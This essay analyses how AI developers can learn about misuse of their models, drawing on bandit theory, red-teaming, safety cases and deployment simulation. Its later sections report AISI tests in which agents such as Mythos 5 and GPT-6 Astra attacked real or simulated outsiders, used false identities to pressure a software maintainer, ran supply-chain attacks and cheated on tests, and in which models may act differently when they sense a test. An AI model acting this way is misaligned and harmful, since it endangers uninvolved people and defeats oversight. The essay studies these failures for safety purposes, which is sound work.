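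Each developer may also prefer to let a rival go first. *Be My Guinea Pig* reports a laboratory experiment in which players could try an uncertain option or learn from others who tried it. When exactly one player tried it in the first round, that player was the one the theory predicted at least 96% of the time. Players undervalued information, but they still acted strategically given the value they placed on it. AI developers may well wait for each other in the same way, and if they all wait, none of them will learn anything.

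Even when one developer experiments first, the others can learn from it only if they see the result. Fudenberg and Levine describe a model by Nöldeke and Samuelson in which players occasionally observe the outcomes of all the games played in a round, so a single player's experiment can eventually correct everybody's beliefs. AI companies publish selected cases of misuse but don't publish their logs, so one company's experiment may not correct the others' beliefs.

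### The price of finding out

A developer that is still in doubt could try wider access to learn more. *Bandit Problems*, by Bergemann and Välimäki, describes a trade-off between exploration (trying each option to find the best one) and exploitation (choosing the option that currently looks best). The cautious developer has so far only exploited, because it compared next year's payoffs from limited access and wide release without counting the value of what it would learn from a year of wide release.

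If one year of wide release settles the question, the developer expects to earn −5 that year instead of a certain 2, an expected loss of 7. It then has a 70% chance of discovering that the rate is low, in which case it earns 10 a year instead of 2. It has a 30% chance of discovering that the rate is high, in which case it returns to limited access and earns 2 as before. The expected gain in each later year is therefore 0.7 × 8, or 5.6, so it takes two later years to make up the loss.

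So a developer that planned only three years ahead, counting the trial year, would open the model. In this case its false belief survives both because the developer is short-sighted and because evidence is missing.

Now suppose the bad outcome has a payoff of −1,000 instead of −40, perhaps because somebody uses the model to start an epidemic. The developer's expected payoff from the trial year is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1,000, or −293, which is 295 less than it would get without the trial. The gain in each later year is still 5.6, so the developer needs 53 later years to come out ahead. Even if it could use what it learned for all its future models, 53 years is much longer than anybody can plan for in AI.

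An unlimited future would not necessarily change this. With a possible loss of 1,000, the developer should always refuse the trial if it discounts future payoffs by more than about 1.9% a year. If the possible loss is 40, that threshold rises to 80%.

A self-confirming restriction can therefore be rational. The developer facing a loss of 1,000 is right not to look for evidence about the public, even though it knows that it has none and that the model is probably safe. If the misuse rate is low, the developer loses 8 every year by keeping the restriction, but it has no good reason to change it.

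All these figures assume that the trial reveals the true misuse rate. Suppose the loss is 40 again, but the developer has only a 50% chance of noticing a high misuse rate within the year. If it noticed nothing, its probability of a high rate would fall from 0.30 to about 0.18, which is still above the 0.16 threshold for limiting access. It would go back to limited access whatever happened, so a single one-year trial would be worth nothing. A second year without noticing a high rate would lower the probability to about 0.10, which is enough to change its policy.

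### A perfect learner can still settle on the worse option

Economists often study exploration by imagining a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", with two arms instead of one. Each arm pays out at an unknown rate, and a gambler learns about an arm only by pulling it. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applied this to a seller who doesn't know how well a product would sell at different prices.

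*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) reports Rothschild's finding that a seller who follows the best possible policy is not, in general, certain to learn the truth eventually. The seller takes the full value of information into account, but that value is limited. After enough bad luck with one price, another trial costs more than the seller expects to gain from it, so the seller abandons that price for good, even though it is sometimes the better one. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the seller calculates exactly what each further trial is worth instead of simply repeating what has worked.

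The payoffs in the example show how often this can happen. Suppose the loss is 40, and the developer can't observe the misuse rate, only whether a year of wide release includes a serious incident. The probability of such an incident is 20% if the misuse rate is low and 80% if it is high. Suppose the developer also plans without an end date and values each year's payoff at 90% of the previous year's. Its best policy is to keep the model open while it puts the probability of a high misuse rate below about 50%.

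The developer starts with a 0.30 probability that the misuse rate is high, so it opens the model. If there is an incident in the first year, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.63, and the developer permanently restricts access. If the first year is quiet, the probability falls to 0.10, and an incident in the second year only brings it back to 0.30. The developer therefore restricts access as soon as years with an incident outnumber quiet years. If the misuse rate is actually low, there is a 25% chance that this eventually happens and the developer permanently restricts a safe model without having made a mistake.

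A more patient developer makes this error less often. One that values each year's payoff at 99% of the previous year's would restrict a model only once years with an incident outnumbered quiet years by three, and would permanently restrict only one safe model in 64. But if the misuse rate is high, this developer takes an average of five years to restrict the model, compared with 1.7 years for the less patient developer, and misuse harms more people in the extra years.

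### How learning dries up

Harrison and colleagues also examine how a short-sighted seller can end up learning nothing more about its customers. In one example, the seller knows that the chance of a customer buying at a price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*, but not which. At a price of 1, both formulas give 50%, so sales at that price can't show which is correct.

A seller that gives the second formula a probability of two-thirds expects to earn the most on the next sale by charging exactly 1. It learns nothing from that sale, so it charges 1 again. The best price would be about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so 1 is the wrong price whichever formula is true. Harrison and colleagues show that sellers with other starting beliefs can gradually approach such a price.

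This problem is surprisingly easy to fix. A seller that always keeps its price some distance from the uninformative one learns the truth exponentially fast. Two small changes to the short-sighted policy also keep the seller's total expected loss, relative to a seller who knew the truth from the start, below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. Restricting access to vetted customers is much like charging the uninformative price, which suggests that a developer worried about misuse should always admit at least a few members of the public.

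People who account for the value of learning when they choose the best action can also get stuck. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) shows that if they care about the future but discount it heavily enough, they can have a positive probability of never learning the truth. As they approach the uninformative action, they learn less from each result, so their beliefs change more slowly and they are less likely to move away from it.

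Loertscher and McLennan also list simpler reasons for not experimenting. Any experiment may involve some minimum loss, or switching between options may itself cause a loss. The uninformative action may also lie at one end of the available range, where a small step away from it typically causes a small loss and yields a proportionally small amount of information. Limited access seems to fit this last case. A developer that admits a few dozen strangers takes a small risk, but it may have to admit many more to learn anything about rare misuse.

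### Cheaper ways to explore

Opening a model to everybody is the experiment with the largest expected loss. If the developer at 0.30 admitted a random tenth of the public for a year, the expected loss would fall from 7 to 0.7, or from 295 to 29.5 where the possible loss is 1,000. If this smaller trial still settled the question, six later years would make up for the loss of 29.5, compared with 53 years for the loss of 295. Settling the question would be hard, though, because a tenth of the public includes only about a tenth of the misusers. If the whole public would produce two serious cases a year, the trial would probably produce none.

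Widening access gradually also lets the developer improve its safeguards between steps, or turn back. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-2 in 2019. It released the weights of the largest version 264 days after announcing the model, although weights can't be recalled once they are released.

Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991) found in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation* that local properties of the payoffs, such as smoothness, are crucial in determining whether someone learning by experiment eventually earns the maximum payoff. If misuse rises steadily as a developer relaxes its vetting in small steps, each step is a reasonable guide to the next. But if misuse stays near zero until the developer accepts anonymous accounts and then jumps, the earlier steps will give the developer false confidence.

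A developer could also randomise admission near its cut-off. Suppose reviewers score applicants from 0 to 100 and admit everyone with at least 70. The developer could also admit half of those who score 60 to 69, chosen by lottery. If those admitted by lottery misuse the model no more often than people who score in the 70s, the developer could lower the cut-off to 60 and hold a new lottery below it.

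The lottery stops reviewers from admitting only the people they trust most. The risk is modest because the applicants in the lottery nearly qualified. For the same reason, a developer can learn almost nothing from the results about an applicant who scores 10.

Lenders can test applicants further below the cut-off because they can cap their losses. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 applicants a year, then chooses 200 of them at random and lends each £100. If 30% of them repay nothing, the bank loses £6,000, but it can estimate the default rate among refused applicants with a margin of error of about six percentage points. It might well earn the money back by lending to the refused applicants who are better risks.

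The AI equivalent of a small loan would be a version of the model with strict safeguards and a cap on use. The developer would learn how many people attempt misuse, but not how many would succeed without those limits. A patient attacker might also behave well until the developer relaxed its checks, whereas a borrower gains nothing by repaying £100 just to mislead the bank.

A developer would probably want to shrink its lottery as it became surer of the answer. Some results on learning in games that Fudenberg and Levine discuss suggest how quickly it could do so. If a learner experiments with probability 1/*t* in period *t*, the expected number of experiments grows without limit, though ever more slowly. But some lessons require two parties to experiment at once. For example, a developer may be able to test its response to a skilled attacker only if it lets in a stranger and the stranger attacks.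 If each party independently experiments with probability 1/*t*, both do so in the same period with probability 1/*t*², and the expected number of joint experiments never exceeds about 1.6, however long they continue.

### Who bears the risk

The developer described so far counts harm to other people as fully as its own losses, but a real company might not. Commey models a private laboratory's aim as its profit minus some share of the harm it causes, and notes that losses from misuse can fall on third parties whom the laboratory does not insure.

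Suppose the −40 in the example consists of 10 in benefits to the developer and 50 in harm to everyone else. A developer that counted only a tenth of that harm would value a bad year at 5. That is more than the 2 it gets from limited access, so it would open the model even if it were certain that the misuse rate was high. Advising such a developer to explore more would only give it a respectable reason to do what it already wanted to do.

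Even a perfectly public-spirited developer would face a deeper objection. If criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital, the patients never agreed to bear that risk, unlike volunteers in a medical trial, who agree to take part and can leave. The patients also gain little from the developer's improved estimate of the model's misuse rate.

A defender of exploration can answer that restrictions also harm people who were not consulted. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The first commercially hosted models they tried refused because the records contained real attack code, so they finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. Commey cautions that nobody has measured how often such refusals occur or how much difference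 GLM 5.2 made.

This answer is persuasive where the possible harm is limited and repairable, as with card fraud that a bank refunds. It is much weaker where one misuse could kill thousands of people. In such cases, a developer may have to keep a belief that it can't responsibly check.

### Two models of release decisions

Two of the 2026 papers work out mathematically when a developer should release a model that would help both attackers and defenders of computer systems. They reach different answers, and neither allows for the possibility that the developer learns about misuse.

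Landolt and colleagues treat the release of an AI model as a game in which the laboratory first chooses how many weeks the defender has the model before the attacker gets it. Each week, the defender can try to find a software flaw, or to write, test or ship a patch. The attacker can try to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped. Each side's chance of success at most of these steps depends on which generation of AI model it has.

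Giving both sides a better model does little to help the defender, who has more steps to complete and whose users are slow to install patches. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly changed. Giving the defender a head start helps more. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates of what the models could do, some head start was better than none in 80% to 95% of the simulations, depending on the pair of models.

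The length of the head start depends on figures that nobody has measured. The success rates came from a panel of five experts simulated with GPT-5.1, and the cost of delay was assumed. Early access remained the best choice across the range of costs that Landolt and colleagues examined, but the best number of weeks varied.

In this game, the laboratory has nothing to learn about misuse, because the attacker always tries to do as much damage as possible and the laboratory knows both sides' success rates. When Landolt and colleagues vary those rates, they solve the game again for each set, as though the laboratory knew the new values too. They leave repeated releases and competition between laboratories to future work.

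Their recommended policy would nonetheless help a developer that was unsure about misuse, because it has an end date. The model becomes public after 24 weeks, and the developer then starts to observe how the public uses it. An open-ended restriction to the same defenders would look the same for those 24 weeks but might never produce that evidence.

Commey compares four ways to release a model: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by public release, downloadable weights with default safeguards, and downloadable weights with few restrictions. Unlike Landolt and colleagues, Commey accounts for attackers finding a substitute for the restricted model, such as a stolen copy or a foreign model. If skilled attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, restriction gives the attackers an advantage.

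A head start protects people only if the selected defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate *μ* per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate *λ*, and the head start lasts *τ* years, the probability of this is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

With *μ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 4, a head start of one year succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely barely helps. With Commey's baseline values, *μ* = 2.5 and *λ* = 0.95, a head start of 1.72 years succeeds about 72% of the time and is the best policy, slightly ahead of downloadable weights with safeguards.

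Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Downloadable weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and downloadable weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. Commey stresses that these figures are not probabilities. They also depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the assumptions. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrower and in 32.3% when they were wider.

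The results depended heavily on the assumed harm from opportunistic misuse, meaning misuse by people who would attack only if access were easy. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations where this harm was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% where it was in the highest. The harm is a fixed input in the model, but a developer with only vetted customers can't measure how many such people there are or how much harm they would do. Commey includes both in a list of six quantities that nobody has measured.

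The developer learns nothing in these models, so they don't count the evidence a policy would produce as a benefit. Counting it would probably favour a public service, which the developer can monitor and close, over downloadable weights, which it can't monitor or withdraw. Commey puts hosted services and restricted access in the same category, so the model can't show whether a developer should move from vetted customers to a monitored public service.

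Commey recommends that developers state in advance what would make them reconsider a release decision, such as new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, or defenders' failure to deploy the protections they promised. A developer that did this would have to review its restrictions from time to time, even if its own records gave it no reason to.

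## What red-teaming can and cannot correct

A developer can learn something about the dangers of wide access without granting it, by asking trusted red-teamers to act like the people it would turn away. The argument that a cautious developer never discovers its mistake assumes that the developer has no other evidence about the public, and a good red team can supply some. The value of that evidence depends on how much the test results would differ if wide access were dangerous rather than safe.

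### What a clean test is worth

The cautious developer in the earlier example gives a high misuse rate a probability of 0.30, and will open its model only if that falls below 0.16. Suppose it hires testers who would break through the safeguards with probability 0.8 if the misuse rate is high and 0.2 if it is low. They try and fail. A failure has a probability of 0.2 if the rate is high and 0.8 if it is low, so

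new odds of "high" = (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.107

which is a probability of about 0.10. The developer opens the model. A single test has done what years of watching vetted customers could not.

The test can also mislead. If the misuse rate is low, the testers break through one time in five. The developer's probability that the rate is high then rises to 0.63, and it restricts a safe model more firmly than before. If the rate is high, the testers fail one time in five, and the developer releases a dangerous model widely. Even so, the test raises the developer's expected payoff for the following year by about 2, before the testers' fees, whereas a trial year of wide release has an expected loss of 7.

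Suppose the testers would break through with probability 0.6 if the rate is high and 0.5 if it is low. A clean test then lowers the developer's probability that the rate is high only to about 0.26. Access stays limited because a clean result is only 1.25 times as probable under a low rate as under a high one, and the developer needs it to be 2.25 times as probable. Four independent clean tests would be enough, but even if the rate is low, the chance that the first four all come back clean is only 6%.

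The developer has to guess how good its testers are, and a wrong guess can matter more than the test result. If it mistakes the weaker team for the stronger one, it will lower its estimate to 0.10 when it should have stopped at 0.26, and will open the model on very little evidence. Red-teaming can therefore cause overconfidence as well as correct excessive caution. One way to check the testers' skill is to give them a version of the model with a known weakness and see whether they find it.

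Repairs make the results still harder to interpret. Suppose the developer fixes whatever the stronger team finds and tests again, for up to three rounds, and that each repair closes only the particular hole the testers used, so their chance of breaking through stays the same. The chance that they fail in at least one round is 99% if the misuse rate is low and 49% if it is high. Someone told only that the safeguards eventually passed should lower their probability that the misuse rate is high from 0.30 to 0.17, which is not quite low enough to justify opening the model.

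When the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 40, the developer should open the model only if it puts the probability of a high misuse rate below about 0.8%. Three clean tests by strong, independent teams would bring the probability below that level, whereas a trial year of wide release would take 53 later years to make up for its expected loss. But teams tend to share blind spots. Suppose that, if the misuse rate is high, there is a 5% chance that the cause is something no team thinks of trying. In that case, tests would come back clean as often as they would if the rate were low. Because of this possibility, the developer's probability of a high rate never falls below 2.1%, however many tests it runs, so it should keep the model restricted.

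### The number that testers can't supply

The misuse rate depends on how many people attempt misuse and what share of attempts succeed. Red-teaming only helps estimate the share that succeed. Testers are paid to attempt misuse, so their behaviour doesn't show how many other people would try.

Suppose a developer thinks the public would make between 2 and 200 misuse attempts per 100,000 conversations, and that between 5% and 50% of them would succeed. The misuse rate could then be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 per 100,000. If red-teaming establishes that exactly 5% would succeed, the range narrows to between 0.1 and 10. The top is still a hundred times the bottom, and more red-teaming would not narrow the range further because the remaining uncertainty is about how many attempts the public would make. The same problem can explain why a skilled tester's chances of breaking through might be as close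 as 0.6 in the dangerous world and 0.5 in the safe one, if the two worlds differ mainly in how many people would try.

The share of attempts that succeed also depends on how hard people try. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its red team needs to find a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way.

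A skilled tester with enough time can get past both the older and the newer safeguards, but the newer ones take more effort. If the time required rose from 10 minutes to 400, idle experimenters would probably give up, while a fraudster who expected to earn thousands from the result would not. To estimate the share of real attempts that succeed from the hours testers needed, the developer must also know how long real attackers persist, which red-teaming doesn't measure.

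The effort required can also fall again without any change to the model. Once somebody publishes a working method, others only have to copy it. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that finds general bypasses for the best-defended systems, so a figure based on hours of human work may already overstate the effort attackers will need.

### A safety case built on testers' time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could use red-teaming results to decide whether to release a model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Here a novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two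 weeks of work. The developer has to show that the expected harm added by the model stays below a threshold.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Testers then try to get answers from the model with its safeguards on, and each answer is scored from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). This produces a curve for each tester relating the requests fulfilled to the time spent getting past the safeguards. Bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer leaves their accounts open and adds time to a tester's total whenever it would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. The developer combines these results into *E*(*r*), the time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

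A second stage, which Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, converts time into risk:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*. Safeguards affect only *p*. If a novice with an unprotected model makes *Q* requests a day, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer:

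*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days)

The developer calculates the risk with the protected model, subtracts the risk that would exist if it had never deployed the model, and compares the difference with the threshold.

Suppose that 100 people a year attempt the harm and that none of them could succeed without the model. If four weeks with an unprotected model would give each person a 5% chance of success, that model would lead to five successes a year. Suppose also that testers find that getting past the safeguards adds eight weeks. If 30% of the people would persist for all twelve weeks and the rest would give up without succeeding, the protected model would lead to 1.5 successes a year.

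The testers supplied only the eight-week figure. Threat experts supplied the 100 attempts and the 30% who persist, and estimated the 5% from tests of what the unprotected model can do. If 1,000 people would attempt the harm instead of 100, the protected model would lead to 15 successes a year, and the testers could not tell this from their results.

The developer also commits to three policies. It tests the model before release and doesn't deploy it if the estimated risk is above the threshold. It keeps testing after release, with testers who can search social media and black markets for new bypasses as an attacker would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, it corrects the problem within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

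Clymer and colleagues check that a month is quick enough by simulating a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, risk takes three months to rise above the threshold, because novices need a long time to do serious harm. They say that the month is arbitrary and leave harms that take only a few days as an unsolved problem.

The simulation assumes that a newly published bypass does not change how many people attempt misuse. This seems doubtful, since a widely discussed method may well attract people who would never have looked for one. Throughout the deployment, the developer described by Clymer and colleagues revises its estimate of the effort misuse requires, but it has no similar routine for revising its estimate of the number of attempts. If the experts' initial estimate of that number was wrong, the monitoring described would not correct it.

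### Are testers as good as attackers?

The safety case depends on the claim that individual testers are on average more competent than individual novice attackers, have resources at least as good, and have enough reason to try hard. Clymer and colleagues list the evidence a developer could offer. It could show that it hires people with a record of getting around safeguards, pays them large sums for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company, since shareholders might want the safeguards to hold. It could also show that it gives testers at least as much information about the safeguards as a novice would have, and that it doesn't train the safeguards on the testers' own requests, except through the routine repairs that real attackers would also face. Training on those requests might produce safeguards that stop these testers and nobody else.

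These are sensible precautions, and they may be enough for lone novices. They would not support a claim about criminal gangs or governments, which can employ people as skilled as the testers for much longer. If the attackers in the example above needed two weeks to get past the safeguards, rather than the testers' eight, their whole effort would take six weeks. If 70% of them would persist that long, there would be 3.5 successes a year, more than twice the estimate.

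A large crowd can also find bypasses that testers miss, even if the testers are better on average. Suppose each person who looks for a general bypass has a 0.1% chance of finding one in a given month. A team of 20 testers would find one about 2% of the time, while 10,000 members of the public would almost certainly find one, and only one of them has to post it online. To account for this, Clymer and colleagues have their testers keep searching for other people's methods after release, but the public can contribute methods for a model only once it has access. A developer that never releases its model to the public can learn what its testers achieve and what people have done to similar models, but not what thousands of strangers would do to this one.

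The safety case depends on the model behaving the same way in use as in testing, an assumption that becomes harder to defend as models get better at recognising tests.

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and suggest that a developer choose cautious values where it is unsure. They also warn that too much caution amounts to raising a false alarm. The uplift model multiplies its inputs, so if a developer's estimates of the number of attempts, the damage from each success, the share of people who persist and their chance of succeeding were each twice the true value, its risk estimate would be 16 times too high. If the developer kept its AI model restricted as a result, nobody would use it in a way that showed the estimates were too high.

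### AISI's test of July 2026

Tests of advanced models often measure something other than what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release a model. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents, meaning models that work through many steps on their own, had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models to compare an older simulated network with a new one. To measure what the models were capable of, it gave them internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

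In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

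The overall figure of 8% combines very different rates for individual models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. The nine Mythos 5 cases were not all independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

These are failure rates, because the people running the test meant no harm and the models misbehaved anyway. They apply to one unusual kind of use, a very hard hacking exercise with safeguards turned off and internet access allowed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules. OpenAI adds that the instructions named several systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. The test doesn't estimate how often the public would encounter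 such a failure. It doesn't estimate a misuse rate either, because nobody asked the models to attack an outsider. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour was in other settings.

The test may be more informative about use by vetted security firms than about use by the public. Developers often apply lighter safeguards to these firms, whose staff give models difficult hacking tasks for legitimate reasons. AISI could switch the classifiers off only because the developers trusted it, so its runs were also a form of limited access.

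Nobody had designed the test to find this behaviour. General monitoring, which was not built to watch the exercise, alerted AISI's security staff to unusual data leaving the system. A narrower test without internet access would probably have missed the problem, but strangers would not have had to fend off an AI agent. Red-teaming is a less risky way to explore a model's behaviour than wide release, but it can still put people at risk who never agreed to take part.

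### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI then tested for this failure deliberately, this time in a simulation with no connection to real systems. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, written by an AI model, in which an agent has failed repeatedly at a hacking exercise and seems to have internet access by accident. The researchers tested whether the agent would then carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target depends on. Other AI models simulated the computers and people the agent dealt with. The researchers ran each scenario five times, again with the classifiers off.

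Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never did. Souly and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound for their scenarios, since some runs ran out of budget before the agent finished.

Small changes to the scenarios greatly changed how often Astra misbehaved. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehaviour in early trials, Astra completed the misbehaviour in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. The only reply it received was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this as permission in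 44% of runs, though a human supervisor might have refused.

Like the July figures, 29.2% is a failure rate for a narrow kind of use without safeguards. To estimate the rate among the public, a developer would also need to know at least how often public conversations resemble these scenarios and what share of attacks the classifiers stop. The test measures neither, and Souly and colleagues don't claim that it does. If one public conversation in 100,000 resembled these scenarios and the classifiers stopped nine attacks in ten, there would be about 29 such failures in every 100 million conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 resembled them and the classifiers stopped only half, there would be about 15,000.

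They name simulation awareness as the main potential limitation, because Astra may have acted more freely when it noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of the same kind on eight models. In 89% of its runs, Astra described the results of its actions as fabricated. Mythos 5 did so in less than 10% of its runs but attempted the final step of an attack in 60%, so awareness of the simulation can't be the whole explanation.

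A rate of zero can also mislead. GPT-5.5 never reached the final step, but its stated reason for stopping was usually a practical obstacle. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 and similar models might attack more often where attacking was easier. A developer that interpreted the zero as good behaviour could be surprised by a more capable successor with the same inclinations.

Asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulation and gradually added information showing that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered, when questioned directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run they observed.

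### One model, four different rates

GPT-5.6 Sol was in both AISI tests and at least two others, with very different results. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports how often models tried to cheat in AISI's ordinary hacking tests. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to achieve the goal. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes a result from OpenAI's own testing.

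| Test | Behaviour counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's ordinary hacking tests | attempted cheating | 12.6% | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% |
| AISI's July test on the live internet | unsanctioned action against outsiders | 3% | Claude Mythos 5, 21% |
| AISI's September simulation | completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% |
| OpenAI's own test | going beyond the authorised target | 48% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |

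The last two rows rank Sol and Astra in opposite orders. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* likewise reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. The developer and the outside testers could both be right, because they set different tasks and counted different things. But a developer that had only its own result would think its new model was safer in this respect, and a reader of AISI's report alone would think the opposite. Neither could tell which model would fail more often in public use without knowing how often the public gives the models each kind of task.

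Capability tests are even weaker evidence of a misuse rate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an AISI exercise from December in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's view that real attackers would also have to deal with safeguards, gain a first foothold and escape detection. The result is strong evidence of what a successful misuser could do, but almost no evidence of how many successful misusers there would be.

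### Who is allowed to test

Testers can correct a developer's beliefs only if they can access the model and report what they find. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) states that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and researchers worried about being sued. Some companies ran access programmes for researchers, but the paper argued that these represented too few communities and could favour people who had connections to the company or shared its values.

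Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they followed its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for doing this research. An attacker could claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or non-profit organisations authorise accounts, or give researchers a transparent way to challenge a suspension.

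Fear of reprisal affects which flaws people report as well as how many. Longpre et al. draw on informal discussions with colleagues to describe researchers who had an incentive to study less serious risks, or who shared findings only with close contacts. The evidence is anecdotal, but if the pattern is common, a developer will receive the fewest outside reports about the harms that worry it most, and might mistake the lack of reports for evidence of safety.

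By 2026 some outsiders had deeper access than the proposal asked for. AISI could switch off developers' classifiers and read models' unedited reasoning, and it was sharing records of the July incident with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. In September 2025 AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, and explored with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre how far computer security's disclosure practices could help with AI safeguards. Companies may also pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find, as Anthropic has done with a bug bounty for Claude Fable 5. But agreements with invited testers do not protect the uninvited researchers for whom the safe harbour was meant.

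Even a generous safe harbour would help least with the models that developers restrict most. Longpre and colleagues were writing about models already open to the public, which anyone with an account can examine. When a developer restricts a model, it can't see how the public would use it, and only people it admits can test it. If it chooses testers who think much as its own staff do, they will probably overlook the same problems, and the developer will be too confident in the model when they find none.

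## Predicting real-world rates from replayed conversations and small samples

Red-teamers look for difficult requests, so their results don't show how often a model would fail in ordinary use. A developer can estimate this more directly by giving a new model recorded conversations from an earlier one and counting how often the new model misbehaves. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and has compared the resulting forecasts with what happened after release.

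### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's researchers set out the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and tried it on successive versions of GPT-5. It has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
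3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, and freeze the resulting rates as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Suppose a user asked the old model to look up a train time. The new model gets the same request and might invent a search result. If it does something like this in 20 of every 100,000 replies, the forecast rate of lying about tools is 20 per 100,000.

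Nine of the 20 behaviours the researchers tracked concern the model's own conduct, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. The other eleven are mostly kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Rates for disallowed content mix failures with misuse, because the graders judge the reply and not the user's reasons for asking.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, the only version for which they fixed a forecast before looking at the outcome. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

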